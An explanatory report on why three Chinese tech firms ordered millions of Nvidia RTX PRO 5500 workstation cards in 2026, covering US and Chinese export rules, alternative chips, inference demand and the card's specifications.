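Free Press Journal reports that, going by the specifications, the RTX PRO 5500 performs about as well as the RTX 6000D. It costs about 63 percent more for the same memory bandwidth, so by the measure in the table it is an even worse deal than the 6000D, which companies had rejected. Yet planned purchases rose from tens of thousands of cards to millions, a change that the card's own qualities can't explain.

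The companies' circumstances had changed much more than the product. Beijing softened its position in 2026, and two of Reuters' sources said hope for stronger chips had faded because US restrictions stayed in place while computing capacity remained scarce. A company choosing a card in October 2026 was therefore less likely to compare it with an H20 that might arrive in a few months, and more likely to compare it with a shortage of computing power.

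## December 2025 to August 2026: data-center chips stay scarce while demand grows

The three companies had few good alternatives to the workstation card. The US government barred the sale of Nvidia's newest accelerators to China. It began licensing the older H200 in early 2026, but the Chinese government let very few into mainland China. Chinese chipmakers could not make enough accelerators, and the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad were of limited use for serving customers at home. Over the same months, the three companies' need for inference rose steeply.

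### The bar on Blackwell accelerators

The B300 was never an option because it belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which "remains strictly banned from direct export to China" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The ban covers Blackwell data-center chips but not workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 5500.

Some barred chips still reached China. By the end of October 2026, unofficial sellers on the mainland were asking more than 20 million yuan (nearly $3 million) for a server with Blackwell chips, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could hardly equip whole data centers this way. Smugglers deal in small batches, and a company caught buying from them could be put on the US trade blacklist and lose access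 to the products Nvidia can legally sell it.

### Washington's terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). The H200 was Nvidia's best accelerator before Blackwell, with the same computing power as the H100 but more memory and higher memory bandwidth. Reuters reported on 31 December that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each, and that Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

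The new licensing policy took effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. The B300's bandwidth, about 8,000 GB per second, is too high for case-by-case review.

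A chip also had to be already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia could not use the rule to sell a chip designed for China, such as the B30A that Alibaba and ByteDance had hoped for in 2025.

The bureau attached conditions meant to put US customers first. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay US orders or use factory capacity needed for US customers' chips. Its total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. To deliver two million H200s to China, Nvidia would first have had to ship four million to US customers, many of whom had moved on to Blackwell. Nvidia might have been unable to fill the December orders even if Beijing had cooperated fully.

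The buyer must also screen the people who use its chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as described in the application.

The testing requirement also let the US government tax the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before sending them to China. On 14 January, Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on such imports, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxed the chips as imports. The duty on a chip valued at $27,000 is $6,750.

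The policy covered only chips going from the United States to customers in China or Macau. The bureau still expected to refuse applications from Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. For example, ByteDance could seek a license for H200s in China, but the bureau would probably refuse one for the same chips at ByteDance's own data center in Malaysia.

By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including all three companies. Each could buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Together the three could buy up to 300,000, far fewer than Chinese companies had ordered in December.

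### Beijing's limits on the H200

Every purchase also needs permission from China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In late January, Reuters reported that Beijing had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. But no chips had arrived by the time Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared ten buyers.

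The first H200s arrived by July. Quaggin reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing on 14 July that "very few" had gone to China or Hong Kong.

That month The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers. According to AsiaOne's summary, the total might be under 200,000 chips, and the companies were to use them for training. Beijing wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

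Even a company that received its full share of H200s was supposed to use them for developing models, so they would do little to relieve a shortage of chips for answering users. Companies had to fill any gap in inference with Chinese accelerators or another Nvidia product that Beijing would tolerate.

In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest of the H200s the US had allowed them to buy outside the mainland, and told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a license for China covers shipments there. But Hong Kong has its own customs border, so chips stored there have not entered the mainland.

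Tom's Hardware reports, however, that Hong Kong cannot power so many chips. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the 600,000 or so that had piled up there by November would need about 420 megawatts, before counting cooling and the rest of each server.

The November figure comes from two people who spoke to Reuters. One person also said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, and three people said small quantities had come in through intermediaries. The number on the mainland by autumn was therefore probably in the tens of thousands, though nobody has published a full count. About 34,000 RTX PRO 5500s would match the memory bandwidth of 10,000 H200s, far fewer than the average of about a million cards that each of the three companies ordered.

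Nvidia's accounts suggest that it sold somewhat more H200s than reached the mainland. In August, the company still expected no data-center revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips. The buyers may have left some of these in Hong Kong. Most of the 600,000 chips there must still have been unsold, because selling them all would have brought in about $16 billion.

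On 17 November, Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned that month, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping these licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not give a reason. Reuters had reported the workstation card orders four weeks earlier, so the announcement cannot have prompted them, but it removed a possible reason to cancel them.

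Beijing's motives were probably much the same as in 2025. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise says Beijing would rather build demand for China's own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Chinese chipmakers can improve their products and software only if large customers use them. The policy hurts companies that need more computing power than the domestic industry can supply.

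### Chinese accelerators

China's leading AI chips are Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Judging by its specifications, the Ascend 910C, the main Ascend chip in 2025, is a serious alternative to Nvidia's older accelerators. In September 2025, Huawei announced the next chip, the Ascend 950PR, aimed at recommendation systems and the first stage of inference, when an AI model processes the user's prompt.

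| Chip | Memory size | Memory bandwidth | Reported production plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3,200 GB/s | about 600,000 |
| Ascend 950PR, as announced | 128 GB | 1,600 GB/s | about 750,000 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | none for 2026 beyond samples |

Huawei's 910C has more than twice the bandwidth of the workstation card and 50% more memory. It performs about 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly four-fifths of the H200's speed. If Huawei could have sold the three companies as many 910Cs as they wanted, they would have had little reason, on hardware alone, to order workstation cards.

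Bloomberg reported the 910C production plan in September 2025, and Reuters reported the 950PR plan in March 2026, adding that ByteDance and Alibaba intended to order the 950PR after testing it. Adding the two figures together could overstate Huawei's output, because both chips use the same production lines and Huawei may have moved capacity from the 910C to the 950PR. Cambricon, Huawei's best-known Chinese rival, planned to make about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Bloomberg.

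Production plans in this industry don't reliably predict deliveries. Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Bloomberg's sources put that year's output of the 910C alone at about 300,000. Whatever the totals for 2026, the three companies had to share the chips with state-owned telephone companies, government data centers and other AI developers in China.

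Chipmaking equipment limits how fast output can grow. The most advanced chips need machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government, under US pressure, has never let it sell one to China. SMIC, which makes most of China's advanced AI chips, uses an older kind of machine and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that only about 20% of the silicon pieces SMIC made for Cambricon's best chips worked.

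Memory is the other bottleneck. The 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and the US government banned sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Huawei had stockpiled Samsung's memory before then. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT might produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei designed its own memory for the 950PR, which reduces its dependence on the stockpile but may be partly why the chip's bandwidth is modest.

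Software also limits the use of Chinese accelerators. Most AI programs are written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a large service to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting the parts that run on the GPU. AsiaOne notes that the H200 is especially useful with Nvidia's software. A large company can manage the conversion for a few stable models, but the work is a greater burden when developers replace their models every few months, as all three companies do. The RTX PRO 5500 also runs CUDA programs, so it has this advantage over Huawei's 910C even though its hardware is weaker.

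### The companies' own chips

All three companies have tried to depend less on suppliers, and Alibaba has gone furthest. Its chip subsidiary, T-Head, presented an accelerator with 96 GB of memory in January 2026. Alibaba uses T-Head's chips itself and rents them to cloud customers. Tencent has backed the Shanghai chip designer Enflame and is by far its largest customer.

ByteDance started later. Reuters reported in February 2026 that it was developing an inference chip, hoped to make at least 100,000 that year, and was negotiating for Samsung to manufacture it. The talks also covered memory supplies, which suggests that ByteDance considered memory as much of an obstacle as chip design.

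A company that designs its own chip still needs a factory to make it. At SMIC it competes with Huawei for limited capacity, and at Samsung or TSMC it faces US rules that became stricter on 19 November 2026. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that the factories now need a license to make chips designed in China, though her short summary does not distinguish between kinds of chip. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a narrower change, in which factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. Either change makes a project like ByteDance's harder.

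### Renting computing abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia's best chips by renting them from foreign companies. US export controls covered where a chip went but set few limits on who used it over the internet, so a Malaysian or Japanese company could buy Blackwell servers and rent them to a Chinese customer. Congressman Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to end the practice, called it "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

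The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had arranged to use about 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company, in a contract worth more than $1.2 billion. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was planning to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese companies dominate the market for rented computing in Southeast Asia.

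Rented chips abroad suit training better than inference for Chinese users. A company can spend weeks training a model abroad, then copy the finished model to China. A chatbot has to send every question to a data center. Sending questions abroad delays the answers, and Chinese law restricts the transfer of personal data out of the country. ByteDance can serve TikTok's foreign users from Malaysia, but it needs chips in China for Douyin and for most of Doubao's users.

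Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, and cites an export lawyer who thinks the training may have happened abroad. The site does not describe the evidence, so the claim may not hold for every model. But it fits the rental deals, and it helps explain why the three companies wanted their new cards mainly for inference, since they could already meet some of their training needs outside China.

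The US government has now restricted this route. Under the rule of 19 November, a data center anywhere in the world needs a license to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts qualifying US-owned buyers. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the licenses, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

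The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, Technopolis News reports. If that is roughly right, overseas data centers were a bigger source of Nvidia computing for Chinese companies than the $35 billion card order would be. The rule came too late to explain the orders Reuters reported in October, but it may have encouraged the further orders that The Information reported on 2 December, since companies losing access abroad would want more chips at home, including for training.

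### Growing demand for inference

ByteDance has published the clearest measure of growth, the number of tokens its Doubao models process each day. The count includes both the text that users and programs send to the models and the text the models write.

| Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 120 billion |
| May 2025 | 16.4 trillion |
| December 2025 | over 50 trillion |
| March 2026 | over 120 trillion |

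The total grew about a thousandfold in less than two years and more than doubled in the last three months. Computing needs grew somewhat less, because engineers keep finding ways to process tokens with less computation and small models handle some of the traffic. But no likely gain in efficiency could offset growth on this scale.

ByteDance's 120 trillion tokens a day average about 1.4 billion a second. If one card handled 2,000 tokens a second, counting prompts and answers for many users, the company would need roughly 700,000 cards. The actual rate per card could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model and the length of the prompts. ByteDance would also need spare capacity for busy hours. An order of around a million cards is therefore large but not absurd for a company whose traffic was still doubling.

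Part of the growth in demand comes from new users. Alibaba relaunched its Qwen chatbot app in November 2025 and said it had passed 100 million monthly users by January. Each user also tends to need more computing than before. A model that reasons before it answers may write thousands of tokens that the user never reads, and an AI agent may call a model dozens of times to complete one task. Video generators such as ByteDance's Seedance need even more computing.

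Alibaba and Tencent have both said they lacked the chips to meet demand. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in November 2025 that the company could not install servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders. Tencent's managers said that month that the company's cloud business would have grown faster with a better supply of AI chips. In March 2026, Alibaba's cloud business announced that it would raise prices for AI computing by up to 34 percent, after years in which Chinese cloud companies had mostly competed by cutting prices.

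Tencent's capital spending fell 24 percent from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2025, to 13 billion yuan, and its managers attributed the drop to the limited availability of AI chips. ByteDance planned capital spending of about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for 2026, including 85 billion yuan for AI processors, according to the Financial Times. In February 2025, Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, and Wu later said that this might be too little.

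Card orders worth more than $35 billion would take over two-thirds of the three companies' combined annual budgets for everything from buildings to network cables. Those budgets total roughly 364 billion yuan, or $51 billion, based on ByteDance's 160 billion yuan, an even yearly share of Alibaba's three-year plan (about 127 billion) and Tencent's 2024 spending (about 77 billion). The companies could have raised their budgets during 2026, but they may also have ordered more cards than they expected to receive.

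### How much of a choice it was

The three companies ordered workstation cards mostly to supplement accelerators, adding computing power that their other sources could not supply. They could not legally import the B300. Chinese companies had tried to buy more than two million H200s in December 2025, but the largest of them got about 10,000 each. The three companies were also buying or developing Chinese accelerators and renting Blackwell chips abroad.

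Prices support this reading. At the $27,000 Reuters reported, an H200 provides 178 GB per second of memory bandwidth per $1,000, compared with 123 for the RTX PRO 5500. The H200 also has NVLink, which makes it far better for models that need several chips. The RTX PRO 5500's one advantage is more memory for the price, at 7.4 GB per $1,000 compared with 5.2. A company free to buy either would probably choose the H200 for most large services.

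But hardly anyone in mainland China could buy an H200 for $27,000. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, AsiaOne reports. That is over $100,000 per chip, including its share of the server, or less than 50 GB per second of memory bandwidth per $1,000. The RTX PRO 5500 is much better value than an H200 at that price, even with the cost of a server for the cards included.

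The companies still had some choice. They could have waited for better chips, as they had in 2025, or limited the growth of their AI services. They could also have put more effort into moving their software to Huawei's chips and booking future production. It is hard to tell whether they preferred the Nvidia card to an Ascend accelerator, because Huawei could not offer them millions of chips either. Their interest in Huawei's 950PR suggests they would have taken both.

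## September 2026: the RTX PRO 5500 and its place under the export rules

Nvidia released the RTX PRO 5500 in mid-September 2026 with a product page and, as far as Lilly could tell, no press release. The card has the same processor as the RTX 5090 gaming card but more than 2.5 times the memory. Its memory bandwidth is just below the level at which the US government reportedly requires a license for exports to China. Its legal position also depends on how Nvidia labels it, because Nvidia would need a license to sell the same hardware to China as a data-center product.

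### The card

The processor is a GB202, the chip in most of Nvidia's high-end Blackwell graphics cards. It consists of blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with 128 ordinary cores and four Tensor Cores. A full GB202 has 192 SMs, but few chips are made without flaws, so Nvidia switches some SMs off. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*, the RTX PRO 5500 has 170 active SMs, which gives it 21,760 ordinary cores.

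Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia built a 600 W workstation monster with 84 GB of memory* that the card's 84 GB of GDDR7 memory comes from 28 chips. Each holds 3 GB, and Nvidia mounts them on both sides of the circuit board to make them fit. The memory has error correction, which detects and repairs the occasional wrong bit. Such errors are rare on one card, but a company running thousands of cards around the clock will see them regularly.

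An operator can divide the card into two parts of 42 GB each. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) explains that each part works as a separate GPU, with its own memory, cache and cores. Two users can therefore share a card without slowing each other down.

The card draws up to 600 watts, a little less than an H200, and Nvidia offers it with air or liquid cooling. The air-cooled version has a blower, a fan that pushes hot air out of the back of the case. Most RTX 5090 cards have open fans that leave much of the heat inside, which is a problem when several cards sit side by side.

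Nvidia presents the card as suited to rack-mounted workstations, which are computers kept in a server room that professionals such as engineers and film editors use over a network. Nvidia lists AI agents, physics simulation and graphics as its uses, according to a launch report on the Chinese portal China.com.

### What Nvidia added and cut

Nvidia builds a family of cards around the GB202. The SM counts below come from TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*, and the core counts follow from them.

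| Card | Active SMs | Cores | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 188 | 24,064 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 170 | 21,760 | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 170 | 21,760 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 6000D (China only) | 156 | 19,968 | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 110 | 14,080 | 48 or 72 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

The new card has 52 GB more memory than the RTX 5090 but 22 percent less bandwidth. For inference, that trade is worthwhile only if the model needs more than 32 GB.

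The RTX PRO 5500 is closest to the RTX 6000D, the card that Chinese companies turned down in 2025. It has the same amount of memory, the same bandwidth and 9 percent more SMs. Nvidia seems to have put the 6000D's memory design on a slightly better grade of chip.

The RTX PRO 6000 is better than the RTX PRO 5500 on every measure in the table and has the same 600-watt limit. Customers outside China therefore have little technical reason to prefer the 5500, and its specifications make most sense for buyers who cannot get the 6000. But Nvidia also sells the 5500 in the United States, unlike the 6000D.

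### Price

The Chinese companies are paying about $11,400 a card, according to two of Reuters' sources. TechRadar reports that the US reseller SHI Government Solutions lists the same card at $17,999. If both figures are right, the Chinese price is 37 percent lower. A discount of that size is plausible for an order of a million cards, and large customers often pay less than a reseller's list price. At the US price, three million cards would cost $54 billion instead of about $35 billion.

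Even the lower price is high compared with earlier Nvidia cards. The RTX 5090 cost $1,999 at its launch in January 2025. According to CG Channel's *NVIDIA launches 72GB RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell GPU* (2025), one US reseller sold the RTX PRO 6000 for $8,565 in 2025, a quarter less than the Chinese buyers are paying for a weaker card.

Memory has become more expensive since then, but TechRadar argues that the extra 52 GB falls far short of explaining the price gap between the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 5500. The rest probably reflects scarcity and the lack of alternatives. TechRadar also notes that these are the only two products built on GB202 chips with 170 active SMs. Nvidia earns far more from such a chip in the workstation card, so it has a strong reason to use it there as long as buyers will pay $11,400.

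### Total processing performance

The main US test is total processing performance (TPP), and the controls on AI chips don't cover a workstation card that scores below 4,800. Nvidia doesn't publish TPP. It advertises its RTX cards by "AI TOPS", which its datasheet for the RTX PRO 5000 defines as trillions of operations per second on 4-bit numbers, with sparsity (NVIDIA, 2026).

The US rules count only the dense speed, which is half the AI TOPS figure. Multiplying the dense speed by 4 bits gives a TPP of twice the AI TOPS, so the limit of 4,800 corresponds to 2,400 AI TOPS.

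| Card | AI TOPS | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 10.7 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 6,704 | 8.9 |
| RTX 5090 D (China only) | 2,375 | 4,750 | 6.3 |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 2,064 | 4,128 | 5.5 |

The figure for the RTX PRO 6000 comes from a copy of Nvidia's specifications in Promise Gulf's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition*, and the figure for the RTX PRO 5000 comes from Nvidia itself. The densities are based on the usual figure of 750 square millimeters for the GB202's area. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell Specs* gives 762, which would lower the densities by less than 2 percent and would not move any of these cards across a legal limit.

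Nvidia does not appear to have published an AI TOPS figure for the RTX PRO 5500, so outsiders cannot calculate its total processing performance (TPP). If the card ran at the RTX 5090's full speed, its TPP would be about 6,700 and it would fall under the export controls. Nvidia could still sell it to China after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), unless officials required a license.

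Alternatively, Nvidia may have slowed the card's AI calculations, as it did with the RTX 5090 D. That card, launched for China in January 2025, has all 21,760 cores of the RTX 5090, but Nvidia cut its AI speed by 29 percent. Its TPP of 4,750 is 1 percent below the limit. With the same cut, the RTX PRO 5500 would need neither a license nor a notification under the published rules.

A cut of this kind is more likely. Nvidia made special versions of the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 to get below 4,800, which suggests that it would rather lose some speed than rely on the notification route. It would also be odd for Nvidia to fit the RTX PRO 5500's memory so closely to one US limit and then exceed another by 40 percent. Tom's Hardware expects performance comparable to the RTX 5090's, but it bases this on the number of cores, and the RTX 5090 D was slower than the RTX 5090 with the same number.

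The orders are some evidence that Nvidia has not slowed the RTX PRO 5500 to a TPP of 4,750. The 72 GB version of the RTX PRO 5000 has 96 percent of the new card's bandwidth and 86 percent of its memory, draws half the power, and by Nvidia's figures has a TPP below 4,800. At full speed, the RTX PRO 5500 would be 62 percent faster than that card at AI calculations. If slowed, it would be only 15 percent faster, and it is hard to see why buyers would want it so much more. However, the companies may have ordered it because Nvidia offered it in quantity, or because their models need the extra 12 GB.

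Published speeds can also be inexact. HMC Tech lists the RTX PRO 5000 at 589.56 trillion dense operations per second on 8-bit numbers, apparently because it assumes a higher clock speed than Nvidia does. That gives a TPP of 4,716, well above the 4,128 calculated from Nvidia's figure. When a card is within 1 or 2 percent of the limit, only the manufacturer's detailed data can show which side it is on.

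The press generally describes the RTX PRO 5500 as complying with the rules. Tom's Hardware does so in its headline, *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*, and 정 writes that the card meets US export rules. A card sold through the notification route would also comply, so readers can't infer its TPP from these descriptions.

### Density and the workstation label

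The workstation label matters because the density test doesn't apply to a workstation chip with a TPP below 4,800. Even with slower AI calculations, the RTX PRO 5500 would have a density of about 6.3, above the 5.92 at which a data-center chip of its speed needs a license.

If the card were labeled for data centers, Nvidia would have to bring its TPP below 4,440 (5.92 times 750) to avoid the license requirement, and would still have to notify BIS. To avoid notification as well, Nvidia would have to bring the TPP below 2,400, where the density falls under 3.2. The workstation label therefore lets Nvidia sell about twice as much computing power per card without a license or notification.

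A license application would probably fail. The more lenient policy of January 2026 covers only chips already on sale in the United States at the time, and Nvidia launched the RTX PRO 5500 eight months later. Nvidia could argue that the GB202 had been on sale since 2025, but BIS would have to accept that a new card with different memory was the same product.

### Two gigabytes per second under the line

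The other known obstacle is the memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB per second that the US government reportedly set by letter in 2025. The RTX PRO 5500's bandwidth is 0.14 percent below that limit.

The design of the memory suggests that Nvidia chose this number deliberately. On the RTX 5090, 512 data lines connect the processor to the memory, and each carries 28 gigabits per second, for a total of 1,792 gigabytes per second. The RTX PRO 5500 has fewer lines, though sources differ on how many. PNY, which sells Nvidia's workstation cards, lists 416, but Lilly suspects this is a typing error for 448. That figure matches the usual layout, in which each pair of memory chips on opposite sides of the board shares 32 lines, so 28 chips need 14 sets of 32, or 448.

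At 28 gigabits per second per line, 448 lines would carry 1,568 GB per second and 416 would carry 1,456, both above 1,400. To get 1,398, Nvidia must have slowed each line to about 25 gigabits per second if the card has 448 lines, or about 27 if it has 416. The RTX PRO 6000 also has memory on both sides of the board and reaches its full 1,792 GB per second, so that layout doesn't require slower memory. The RTX PRO 5000 also runs its memory at full speed, and its 384 lines carry 1,344 GB per second.

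The card is also below the reported limits of 1,100 GB per second for links to other chips and 1,700 for links and memory combined. Its PCIe connection carries about 128 GB per second, counting both directions, and adding memory bandwidth brings the total to about 1,526.

### Can a card for racks be a workstation card?

The exemption applies to chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", but the note that contains it does not define a data center. A card for rack-mounted computers in a server room is a borderline case.

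The card fits Nvidia's workstation label because it has monitor sockets, video encoders and drivers for professional graphics software, which an inference server does not need. Nvidia also markets such cards explicitly for servers. In its datasheet, Nvidia describes the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition as the "most powerful Blackwell data center platform for AI and visual computing" (NVIDIA). The RTX PRO 5500 comes in a Workstation Edition, and Nvidia does not appear to have announced a Server Edition.

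Other features suit a data center as well as a workstation. Companies divide GPUs into isolated parts mainly when several people or programs share a machine, and blower or liquid cooling lets them pack cards closely together. On its product page, Nvidia advertises the closely related RTX PRO 6000 series as suitable for everything "from desktop to data center". The same slogan on the RTX PRO 5500's page would undermine the exemption.

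The Chinese orders are clearly not for workstations. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have fewer than half a million employees between them, so three million cards would be more than six for every employee. A buyer's plans don't change a card's legal category. But if Nvidia's sales staff promoted the card to these companies as hardware for inference servers, an official could reasonably call that marketing for data centers, which could change the category. What Nvidia told its customers is not public.

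Past practice favors Nvidia and gives it the better case on the wording of the exemption. BIS has long accepted that the same chip design can be used in both a controlled server card and an exempt gaming card, as with the L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti. In 2025 Chinese companies tested the RTX 6000D with server suppliers, and the US government is not known to have objected.

The sale is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed the 2023 limits mainly to hinder the training of large models, and a workstation card is poor at training. But BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, is meant to deny China computing power for "training or running of advanced SI models". SI, short for Super Intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The three companies want the cards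 for running models.

With a TPP of 4,750 each, three million RTX PRO 5500s would have the combined computing power of about 900,000 H200s and the combined memory bandwidth of about 870,000. Washington has approved up to 300,000 H200s for the three companies, with strict conditions on each sale, while exempt workstation cards have no such conditions and no limit on quantity.

These totals overstate the cards' usefulness, since separate cards with slow links cannot work together as H200s can. Nvidia is also unlikely to deliver close to three million cards to these buyers soon. Even so, it is inconsistent to count H200s carefully while setting no limit on the number of workstation cards.

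One can reasonably argue for leaving the exemption alone. The same November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. Recommending videos and products is a core part of ByteDance's and Alibaba's businesses. Keeping the exemption also spares BIS from licensing millions of ordinary graphics cards, most of which go to people with no interest in large AI models.

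### The response in Washington

No US official or member of Congress appears to have taken a public position on whether the RTX PRO 5500 belongs under the exemption. The political argument so far has been about Nvidia's sales to China in general, and it grew much more heated in the weeks after Reuters reported the orders.

On 12 November, the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's general counsel Tim Teter and Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, to appear before Congress. It was their second such request, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). The same day, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that other lawmakers wanted investigations of Nvidia, new limits on chip exports and closer oversight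 of the Commerce Department.

ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026) summarizes a television discussion among four House Republicans, recorded on 3 December. Don Bacon of Nebraska said Congress had to find out which chips had gone to China and who had approved the sales, and asked whether the commerce secretary had approved them. Mike Turner of Ohio complained that the administration was withholding information from the House.

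In answer to Bacon's question, the RTX PRO 5500 may not have needed anyone's approval, provided that its TPP is below 4,800 and officials accept its label. Nvidia could remove much of the doubt by publishing the card's AI TOPS.

Nvidia publicly responded to the reports by blaming "outdated" curbs, according to the headline of Stan's article. The complaint has some basis, since the 4,800 limit dates from October 2022 and Nvidia's top gaming card passed it that same month. Each new generation puts more of the company's ordinary products over the limit. Supporters of stricter controls could call the rules outdated for the opposite reason, because the published limits don't account for memory and were set when regulators worried mostly about training.

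정's article on the later orders describes Chinese companies as avoiding US rules in its headline, but explains in the text that the card satisfies those rules.

The bureau's summary of the November rule mentions no change to the treatment of workstation cards, so the rule did not resolve their status. The new limits on foreign data centers apply to controlled chips, so they probably would not cover a card that is exempt from the AI-chip controls. A company in Malaysia might then be able to fill a data center with RTX PRO 5500s and rent them to ByteDance.

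BIS could close the gap fastest by sending Nvidia another letter with a lower bandwidth limit or a new limit on memory size, which could take effect at once, as the H20 restriction did. But a limit low enough to cover this card might also cover gaming cards, such as the Chinese version of the RTX 5090, which has a bandwidth of 1,344 GB per second. BIS could instead rewrite the exemption to exclude very large orders from companies that run data centers. This would not affect gamers and engineers, but buyers could split their orders among subsidiaries and dealers to stay under any threshold.

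The public can comment on the November rule until 18 January 2027. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS issued it amid predictions of intense congressional oversight, so further changes are possible. Nvidia plans to start commercial deliveries of the card in the first quarter of 2027, so the government has time to act before most of the cards ship.

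## What AI work the card can do

The RTX PRO 5500 is well suited to AI models that fit on one card and to jobs that need a lot of calculation but little memory traffic. It is much weaker at running the largest models and poor at training them. Nvidia has not yet shipped the card in volume, so these judgments are based on its specifications and on tests of the RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090, which use the same processor design.

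### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Prefill speed depends mostly on computing power, and decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

In prefill, the GPU reads each parameter from memory once and applies it to every token in the prompt. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 billion operations per token, or about 512 trillion for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. These figures exclude attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, which adds more computation as prompts get longer.

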